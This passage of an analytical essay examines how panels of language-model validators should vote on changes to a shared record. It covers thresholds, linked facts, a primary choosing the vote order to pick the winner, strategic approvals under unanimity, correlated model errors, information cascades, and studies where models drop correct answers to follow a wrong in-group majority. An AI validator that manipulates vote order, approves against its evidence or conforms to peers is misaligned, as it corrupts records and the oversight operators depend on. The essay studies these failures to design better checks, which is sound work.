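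Each vote also costs money, and Sah and Stiglitz include this cost in their model. Their *hierarchy* consults members one at a time and stops at the first rejection. It makes the same decisions as a unanimous committee, but with the error rates above it needs an average of 3.4 votes on a good proposal and 1.3 on a bad one. Under a three-of-five rule, voting can stop after three approvals or three rejections, which takes an average of 3.6 votes on good proposals and 3.8 on bad ones. Voting one at a time is slower, though, because a language model may take minutes to vote and five models could vote in parallel.

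A *polyarchy*, in which any single member can approve a project, is the opposite extreme. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. That may be true of an economy in which separate firms pay for their own bad projects. But a bad entry in a shared record affects every agent that relies on it, and a threshold of 1 would accept 76% of bad proposals.

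### Votes on linked facts

Even accurate validators can commit a contradictory record if they vote separately on facts that depend on each other. Suppose a warehouse may sell pumps only if they have arrived and passed inspection. Three agents accept this rule but read the evidence differently.

| | The pumps have arrived | They passed inspection | They can be sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
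| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. If the ledger commits all three majority decisions, the record will list pumps that have arrived and passed inspection but can't be sold. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, including majority voting, can treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike and always turn consistent individual judgments on such linked questions into a complete and consistent set.

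One solution is to vote only on the first two facts and let code work out the third. Another is to vote only on whether the pumps can be sold. In the example, the first method releases the pumps and the second holds them back. Suppose each agent judges each of the first two facts correctly 80% of the time, independently. When the pumps can be sold, voting on the facts releases them 80% of the time and voting on the conclusion releases them 70% of the time. When one of the two facts is false, voting on the facts wrongly releases the pumps 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the conclusion. The choice again depends on κ.

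A third solution is for the agents to vote on complete versions of the record that code has already checked for contradictions. Any version that wins is then consistent, but the vote may not produce a winner. In the example, each agent would vote for its own version and the result would be a three-way tie. The number of possible versions also grows quickly with the number of entries, and ten yes-or-no entries allow up to 1,024 combinations. This method works best when the agents choose among a few proposed versions.

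An invariant can also reject any entry that contradicts earlier ones. This keeps the record consistent, but the first two entries to commit determine the third. If the agents vote on "arrived" and "passed inspection" first, the pumps are for sale. If they vote on "can't be sold" and "arrived" first, the agents can no longer record that the pumps passed inspection, although two of the three believe they did.

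A higher threshold sometimes prevents the problem. If all three contradictory statements pass with at least four approvals out of five, each has at most one dissenter, so at least two agents must have approved all three. That is impossible if every agent votes consistently. However, a higher threshold also leaves some questions undecided. A language model may still contradict itself between votes, so the record needs an automatic check for contradictions.

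### Rival amendments and the power to order them

Votes between rival changes can go in circles. Suppose the record must name one storage bay for the pumps, and three agents rank the bays differently:

- Agent A prefers X, then Y, then Z.
- Agent B prefers Y, then Z, then X.
- Agent C prefers Z, then X, then Y.

X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If the record names X, a majority will approve changing it to Z, then to Y, and then back to X. All three commits are valid, but the pumps end up where they started, and the agents could keep moving them indefinitely.

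If the agents hold only two votes to choose among proposals X, Y and Z, the order decides the winner. If they vote on X and Y first, then on the winner and Z, Z wins. Starting with Y and Z makes X win, and starting with X and Z makes Y win. The proposal that enters last always wins in this example, so an agent that controls the order can choose the outcome without casting a dishonest vote. In PBFT, the primary controls the order, and the protocol doesn't stop it from putting its favourite proposal last.

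If three agents ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18. Agents answering the same factual question should produce fewer cycles. Agents with different priorities, such as cost, speed and safety, could produce more.

Fixing the order, for example by a random draw after proposals close, takes control of it away from the primary. The winner still depends partly on luck, but nobody can choose it by setting the order. Agents can also rank all the options in a single vote, with a rule for resolving cycles, such as keeping the current entry. Ranking doesn't rule out tactical voting. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic voting rule that can elect three or more options either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting its preferences.

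Requiring four approvals out of five rules out cycles among three or four options, for the same reason it rules out contradictions among three statements. But it favours whatever is already in the record. If X is recorded first, it may stay there even though three of the five agents would prefer Z.

### Strategic votes under unanimity

In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring unanimity can make juries more likely to convict innocent people if jurors vote strategically. The same reasoning applies to validators, so unanimity is not necessarily the safest rule for a valuable record.

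Suppose κ is 4 and all five validators must approve. One validator judges a proposal to be bad. Its vote matters only if the other four approve, so it can assume that they have. If they voted on their own evidence, four favourable judgments and one unfavourable one are 28 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. Since 28 is greater than 4, the validator should approve the proposal even though its own evidence suggests the proposal is bad.

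If all five validators reason like this, an approval is weaker evidence that a proposal is good, so each validator has less reason to ignore its own evidence. In equilibrium, each validator approves about 24% of the proposals it judges to be bad, and the panel accepts 44% of good proposals and 1.5% of bad ones. With honest votes and a threshold of 4, the panel would accept about the same share of bad proposals (1.6%) but 74% of good ones.

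Under unanimity, strategic voting makes false acceptances about 15 times as common as honest voting would. The total loss is still slightly lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.68 for honest voting, because honest validators would reject so many good proposals. The main fault therefore lies in the unanimity rule, not the validators' strategy. Adding validators doesn't help. With nine, the panel accepts fewer good proposals (41%) and more bad ones (1.9%).

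Sah and Stiglitz also considered strategic voters and concluded that such voters would follow their evidence. But they compared this only with voting against the evidence. They did not consider members that approve regardless of the evidence, which unanimity can encourage.

Choosing the right threshold removes this incentive. If four approvals are required, a validator's vote matters only when exactly three of the others approve. If its own evidence is unfavourable, the overall ratio is 2.3, which is below a κ of 4, so the validator should reject. If its evidence is favourable, the ratio is 28, so it should approve. Voting honestly is best either way, provided the validators weigh errors as the operator does. The argument fails if, for instance, the system pays them for siding with the majority.

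### Experiments with language-model agents

The calculations above treat a validator as a pair of error rates. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested how the decision rule affects groups of real models that first discuss a question. In their main experiment, three agents running Llama 3 8B took on different expert roles. They compared two kinds of rule:

- With *consensus* rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous message. The discussion ends when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agree.
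- With *voting* rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then choose between their answers. They cast one vote each, rank the answers, divide 25 points among them or approve as many as they like. A tie leads to another round of discussion, up to a limit of five rounds.

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, because consensus scored on average 2.8 percentage points higher than voting on three knowledge tests and 13.2 points lower on three reasoning tests.

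*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiments, adds a set of hard maths problems and results for the larger Llama 3 70B. The table gives average scores in per cent. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which lets agents approve several answers. The single agent uses the larger model and reasons step by step.

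| Test | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B | Single agent, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
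| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| Math-lvl-5 (hard maths) | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 26.7 |

The recommendation to use voting for reasoning tasks is weaker than the 13.2-point average gap suggests. Two-thirds of that gap comes from MuSR, where the small model had trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules. The gap disappeared with the larger model, which did follow them. StrategyQA shows almost no difference, and on the hard maths problems the larger model did about twice as well with consensus as with voting. Voting is consistently better only on SQuAD 2.0.

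The single agent also beat both group averages on five of the seven tests. In Kaesberg's rough measurements on the smaller model, voting took about 15 times as long to compute as a single agent reasoning step by step, and consensus took about five times as long. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they are a good reason to test any panel against a single agent.

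SQuAD 2.0 also comes close to testing false acceptance, because some of its questions have no answer in the text and the right response is to say so. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and stricter consensus rules did better still. Kaesberg explains that under voting, one agent could fall for a misleading question and persuade others to vote for its answer. These results fit Sah and Stiglitz's model, in which a higher threshold protects against bad proposals but also rejects some good ones.

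When agents could approve several answers on MMLU, they approved so many that the votes often tied, leaving 59% of cases without a decision. Approving too readily could also affect shared records, where validators usually vote yes or no on one proposal at a time, because a model that approves nearly everything adds almost no information to the vote. Asking validators to choose between a proposal and a specific alternative, such as leaving the record unchanged, might work better.

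Agents also did better when they worked more independently. Average accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 7.4 points when they saw each other's answers only between rounds and couldn't discuss them. On the same test, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion, though both trends were noisy.

In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring validators' error rates, Kaesberg and colleagues showed individual agents deliberately wrong answers and asked whether they wanted to challenge them. The agents challenged about 75% and let about 25% through, which matches *p*(bad) in the five-validator example. The share they challenged ranged from around 60% on the least favourable tests to 99% on SQuAD 2.0. At a 40% miss rate, a three-of-five majority of independent validators would accept 32% of bad proposals. An operator should therefore measure these rates on the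 kinds of proposals the panel will judge.

Two details of the experiments would be unsafe in a system that changes shared state. Under the consensus rules, the last agent writes the final answer after the others have agreed, so the result may differ from what they approved. Validators should instead vote on the exact change that the system will commit. When a vote produces no winner, the experiments use one agent's answer anyway, but shared state should stay unchanged in that case.

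## Errors that validators share

The thresholds calculated above assume that validators err independently. If they do, five validators that each approve a quarter of bad proposals will accept about 10% of them by majority vote. If all five erred on exactly the same proposals, the majority would accept 25%, the same as one validator. Real panels fall between these extremes, and in recent measurements many did little better than a single validator.

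### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Validators that have something in common can make the same error without communicating or having the same goal. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of public text, so they can all learn the same popular misconception. Some are modified versions of the same base model and inherit its faults. Models from one developer usually share training methods as well as data. If an operator gives every validator the same ambiguous prompt, several will probably misread it in the same way. Shared evidence that is wrong, such as the misprinted delivery note, has the same effect.

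*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, using more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions for each. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

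Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a panel from the best models available. One likely reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on the misleading ones. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark several good models wrong for giving the same right answer.

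Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public record of a connection between them.

Some models also judged the answers of others. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A validator that checks a proposal from a related agent could similarly accept errors it would have made itself.

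### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the output that most versions give. The argument for its reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

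Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight were wrong at once. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

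Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The same few bugs appeared across languages and agents, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

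Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been less than one, so a reliability estimate that assumes independence can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### How many votes a panel is worth

One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent validators would give the same information. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average of *N* scores is then

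(σ² ÷ *N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

For independent votes the second factor is 1. The panel's average is therefore as noisy as the average of

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which is called the *effective number of votes*. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3. The formula gives 8 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.6 effective votes. Adding more validators soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand validators are worth 3.3 votes.

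Several groups have measured shared errors among language models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied labels for online products, 21 judges made by combining models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes. These correlations are much higher than the 0.08 that Patel and colleagues reported for their voting system, though the tasks were different.

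The panel in *SynthAVE* had only 2.6 effective votes but still beat every one of its members. The effective number of votes describes how noisy the panel's average is, not how likely a majority is to be wrong. That probability depends on how the members' errors coincide, which takes a fuller model to describe.

### Why the error never reaches zero

Li and Hai use a *one-factor model*, borrowed from the study of loans that default together. For each proposal, validator *i* has a hidden score

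*Z*ᵢ = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × *ε*ᵢ,

where *W* and each *ε*ᵢ are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). *W* is the same for every validator and can be thought of as how misleading the proposal is. *ε*ᵢ belongs to one validator alone. The validator votes correctly if its score is at or below Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is its accuracy, Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that function. Each validator is then right with probability *p*, whatever the value of ρ.

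As the panel grows, the private parts balance out, with half of them above zero and half below. The majority is then right whenever √ρ × *W* is below Φ⁻¹(*p*), so an infinitely large panel is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ).

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and √0.6 is about 0.77, so adding validators cannot bring the error below Φ(−1.09), or about 14%.

| Validators, each right 80% of the time | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, ρ = 0.6 |
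|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 14% |

The effective-votes formula uses the correlation between recorded errors, while the one-factor model uses the correlation between hidden scores, which is usually larger. The two are easy to confuse. At 80% accuracy, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.37. Using 0.6 in the effective-votes formula would give eight validators 1.5 effective votes instead of 2.2. Using 0.37 in the formula for the infinite panel would give an error of 8% instead of 14%.

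### Measurements on 28 models

Li and Hai estimated these correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and eight were commercial or hosted models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking maths solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted on each item four times, including three times with some randomness in its sampling.

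Asking the same model again barely helped. The median score correlation between repeated samples was 1.00, and a majority of three samples lowered the loss by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85. For validators that are right 80% of the time, an infinite panel would be wrong in about 4% of cases at a correlation of 0.24 and 18% at 0.85, so the choice of which models to combine matters a great deal.

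Li and Hai also tested whether knowing the correlations leads to better thresholds. They estimated error rates and correlations from half the items, chose a threshold for each panel, and measured the loss on the other half. The loss is the one defined earlier, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Weighing costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
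| Weighing costs, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

The last method cut the loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About 82% of that reduction came from weighing the costs, which needs only the previous section's arithmetic. Modelling the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss much less, presumably because neighbouring thresholds often perform about equally well.

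The models in the main experiment had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first, so their errors may have been cruder than those of validators in actual use. When Li and Hai repeated the votes with reasoning allowed, the correlation on bad items in fact-checking fell by 0.19 among 11 open-weight models. Among the eight commercial and hosted models, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 in fact-checking and from 0.78 to 0.76 on misconceptions. Very few pairs of these models gave usable estimates, so the changes are uncertain, but there is little sign that reasoning makes the strongest models err more independently.

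### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

With independent errors, more approvals are always better evidence. This can fail if validators err together more on bad proposals than on good ones.

Suppose five validators each independently approve 80% of good proposals. One bad proposal in ten relies on a misprinted document, and all five approve it. They judge the other bad proposals independently, and each approves one in six. Each validator therefore approves 25% of bad proposals overall, as in the earlier example.

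| Approvals | Share of good proposals | Share of bad proposals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 20.5% | 2.9% | 7 |
| 4 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.3% | 142 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 10.0% | 3.3 |

Four approvals and one objection are now much stronger evidence than five approvals, because a good proposal often draws one mistaken objection, while a misprint draws none. If κ is 4, the ratio for five approvals is too low to justify a commit, whereas it would be above 300 if errors were independent.

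At κ = 4, the best threshold also drops, from four approvals when errors were independent to three here. Requiring a fourth approval doesn't stop the misprints, which get all five approvals, but it blocks many good proposals. The loss is 0.59 with a threshold of three and 0.67 with four.

Li and Hai show the same reversal in their model with nine validators, where unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than eight approvals out of nine. This reversal is probably unusual. The average correlations in their open-weight data were almost equal, at 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones, though some pairs of models differed much more. Unanimity is also less suspicious when validators seldom reject good proposals. If each of the five approved 99% of them, 95% of good proposals would pass unanimously, and the ratio for five approvals would rise to 9.5. It is reasonable to check what evidence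 the validators shared before committing a high-stakes proposal that they approved unanimously.

### A majority that lost to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

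The majority's score was higher than the scores of 11 of the 15 models and well above their average of about 75%. An operator who didn't know which model was best would have gained by taking a vote. But 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time, so the shared errors lowered the majority's score considerably. Giving the weakest models the same vote as the strongest probably lowered it somewhat too.

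Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Models can make the same errors when they lack the same evidence, as some of the hardest questions show. Two of these questions concerned a government resolution that nobody had attached. One model answered one of them correctly, and none answered the other correctly. Another question depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Adding a sixteenth model with the same gaps would have helped little.

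### Different prompts and different models

The simplest way to try to make validators differ is to give copies of one model different instructions. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The system made eight attempts at each problem with the model gpt-oss-120b and took a weighted vote. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a range of 34 to 42. Three mixtures of prompts, which used instructions such as starting from small cases or working backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38.

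These results show no reliable benefit from diversity, but they also don't support Nitarach's stronger claim that more diversity makes performance worse, because each mixture had only one run and all three scores were within the normal variation.

Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already removed the correlation between attempts. A bigger flaw in this explanation is that the estimate behind it calculates both the accuracy and the correlation from the same few votes on a single problem. With *N* attempts, the estimated correlation is then −1 ÷ (*N* − 1) whenever the votes include both right and wrong answers. For eight attempts, that is −0.14 no matter how their errors are related. The experiment therefore shows that the prompts didn't help, but not why.

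Changing the model had a much larger effect. A smaller model from the same developer solved an average of 31 problems with the same number of attempts. Replacing a weak validator with a better one may help more than any variation in prompts.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether mixing model families reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the effective-votes formula, a panel of any size would count as at most 1.9 votes in the first case and 2.9 in the second. But Li and Hai found no reliable difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after controlling for model ability and task. In the Colombian study, models of similar ability answered most alike, and Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found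 that neither model family, prompt style, nor training seed (the random starting point of training) explained the shared errors well.

Using several model families is still sensible, since it sometimes helps and a flaw in one developer's training is less likely to affect the whole panel. But the benefit isn't reliable enough to assume without measuring it, and adding a much weaker model for variety can make the panel worse.

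### Different evidence

A panel can also divide the evidence, with some validators reading the delivery note and others checking the purchase order or the scanner's count, so that a misprint doesn't mislead all of them. If three validators read the note and two have other evidence, a three-of-five rule will still commit a misprinted figure from the note. The rule should therefore require an approval based on each kind of evidence, such as the note and the scanner's count. If 2% of notes and 2% of scans are wrong, independently of each other, both will be wrong for 0.04% of deliveries, and the two validators will approve the same wrong figure only if both errors produce the same number.

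The sources also need to be actually independent. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier N-version programming experiment that used specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so the same misunderstanding could easily appear in each. Similarly, a purchase order and a delivery note are poor checks on each other if the supplier's software fills in both.

Giving validators outside evidence to check against is the most convincing remedy in principle, because it removes a cause of shared errors instead of relying on different models to respond to that cause differently. Direct evidence for it is limited. Manrique and colleagues recommend giving models access to authoritative legal sources but tested them without any. Nitarach suggests running code to check candidate answers against the conditions of the problem but does not test this as a way of choosing between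 them.

### Auditing the reasoning

A vote count discards the validators' reasons. If one of five validators correctly objects that the purchase order was for only 15 pumps, four approvals will still outvote the objection.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system that evaluates agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the agents disagree. Another model, the auditor, reads the steps just after each branch and picks the better supported path. The researchers trained the auditor on examples in which the majority's branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority.

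Accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher with the auditor than with majority voting, averaged over four kinds of multi-agent system. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the auditor recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on a set of school maths problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. It also overturned about 3% and 8% of correct majorities, respectively.

Yang and colleagues used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit was smaller for stronger models. For the strongest, it was 0.4 to 0.7 points on school maths. They also acknowledge that auditing can do little when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. With the misprinted note, the tree would have had a single branch, leaving the auditor nothing to compare.

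### Setting the threshold from past errors

An operator that can't remove shared errors can still measure them, using past proposals that someone has since confirmed as good or bad. If the panel is fixed, the operator can have it vote on these proposals, count how many good and bad ones get at least *k* approvals, and calculate the loss for each *k*. The counts already include the effect of shared errors, so the operator doesn't need a model of correlation.

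The one-factor model and its more detailed versions are useful when the operator wants to compare panels it hasn't tried, or has too few examples to count rare combinations, but they also introduce estimation problems. Li and Hai had to adjust 77% of their panels' correlation tables because the raw estimates were mathematically inconsistent, and they couldn't estimate correlations at all for models that approved or rejected nearly everything.

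Measuring rare failures requires a large collection of proposals. If none of 100 known bad proposals gets past the panel, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%. The collection also leaves out errors that nobody has discovered. Until someone counts the pumps on the shelves, the collection will include the delivery of 51 as a good proposal that all five validators correctly approved.

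## Votes influenced by other votes

Validators from different developers, working from different documents, may make independent errors when they vote alone. Their errors are no longer independent once each validator can see earlier votes before casting its own, because one early mistake can influence every later vote. Discussion before a vote carries the same risk, but it also lets validators correct each other.

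### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that earlier decisions can influence later ones even when everyone reasons correctly. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private piece of evidence and can see the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them.

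Suppose the warehouse validators vote publicly, one at a time, on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each validator's own check is right 70% of the time, independently of the other checks. The validators consider approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one equally harmful.

1. The first validator has only its own check, so it votes accordingly.
2. The second validator can infer the first one's result from its vote. If its own check agrees, it votes the same way. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
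3. Suppose the first two both approved. This is about three times as likely for a good proposal (59.5%) as for a bad one (19.5%). If the third validator's own check is unfavourable, that result is only 2.3 times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one. The two approvals outweigh it, so the third validator approves whatever its check showed.
4. The third vote therefore reveals nothing about the third check. The fourth validator is in the same position as the third and also approves, as does everyone after it.

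Economists call this an *information cascade*. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third validator starts again as the first did. With *p* as the accuracy of each check, the probability that a long sequence settles on the wrong answer is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) ÷ (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)),

which is about 25% when *p* is 0.7. An open vote among 11 validators produces a wrong majority equally often, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of a single validator. If the same 11 voted in secret, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time.

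A cascade also makes weak evidence look strong. Ten approvals out of ten in a secret vote would be about 4,800 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. In the open vote the ratio is still three, because only the first two votes carry any information.

If validators publish the results of their checks as well as their votes, contrary results keep accumulating, and enough of them will reverse a run of wrong votes. The eleventh validator would know all 11 results and would err about 8% of the time, as often as a majority vote taken in secret. Cascades are fragile even when validators publish only their votes, because one new public fact can outweigh the little evidence behind them. A scanner count might reverse the remaining votes, but it would come too late if the proposal had already committed.

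People in laboratory versions of this game often follow their own evidence when the model predicts that they will imitate others. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do the same.

### How strongly models follow a majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measures how strongly a majority influences agents that have no other basis for choosing. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The agents choose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z", and start evenly split. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it the other agents' current choices and asks which option it supports.

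Let *m* be the lead of option k, as a share of the group. If 60% support k and 40% support z, *m* is 0.2. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose k closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The models differed only in β, the *majority force*. At β = 0, an agent tosses a coin. At β = 1 and a 60–40 split, it chooses k about 60% of the time, which leaves the split unchanged. At β = 4, it chooses k 83% of the time, so the lead grows.

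Full agreement within a reasonable time requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became unlikely above a certain size. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

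*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its reanalysis, agents followed a clear majority in groups of any size, but had more trouble detecting a narrow one as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models could count such lists about equally well at any length, which is some evidence against this explanation. The limit matters little for a panel of five or nine validators, where the main concern is how readily they follow each other.

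Following the majority is sensible when the options mean nothing, and the prompt didn't include the agent's own previous choice. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would give up a well-founded judgement, or how often a group would agree on a wrong answer. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the paper, says that a follow-up study found groups in complete agreement on wrong decisions, but doesn't say how often this happened.

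In a preliminary test, De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", and the models preferred "yes" so strongly that even a unanimous group didn't always sway them. Most votes on proposals are yes-or-no questions, so a similar preference among validators would increase false acceptances.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed each agent the titles of 48 new songs. Each agent read the lyrics of four and decided which of those to recommend. Some agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they ran eight parallel populations of 720 agents with the counts visible, and another eight in which the most recommended songs were also listed first.

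Different groups of agents recommended almost the same songs when they saw no counts, but each group developed its own favourites when the counts were shown. In all 13 models, when popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts. In the human experiment that inspired the study, 15 of 16 groups moved back towards people's independent preferences over time, but the models did not do so consistently. The comparison is loose because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics.

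More capable models were less influenced by the counts, whereas in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment they followed the majority more closely. This is probably because a capable model can form its own judgement of lyrics but has no basis for choosing between "k" and "z". Neither choice has a right answer, so neither experiment measures how often visible votes cause mistakes.

### Giving up a correct answer

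In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from each of seven supposed peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first.

These rates depended on whether Soffer and colleagues told a model that its peers belonged to its own group or to a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans, two model families, or "Blue" and "Green". In some trials, an eighth peer, the ally, gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer when they didn't reason first.

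| Group of the wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Different | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

In classic experiments on people, one ally who answered correctly cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Here, an outsider's correct answer made the models more likely to side with their own group's mistake. In a panel made up mostly of one developer's models, a correct objection from another developer's model could therefore increase support for the wrong answer. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects.

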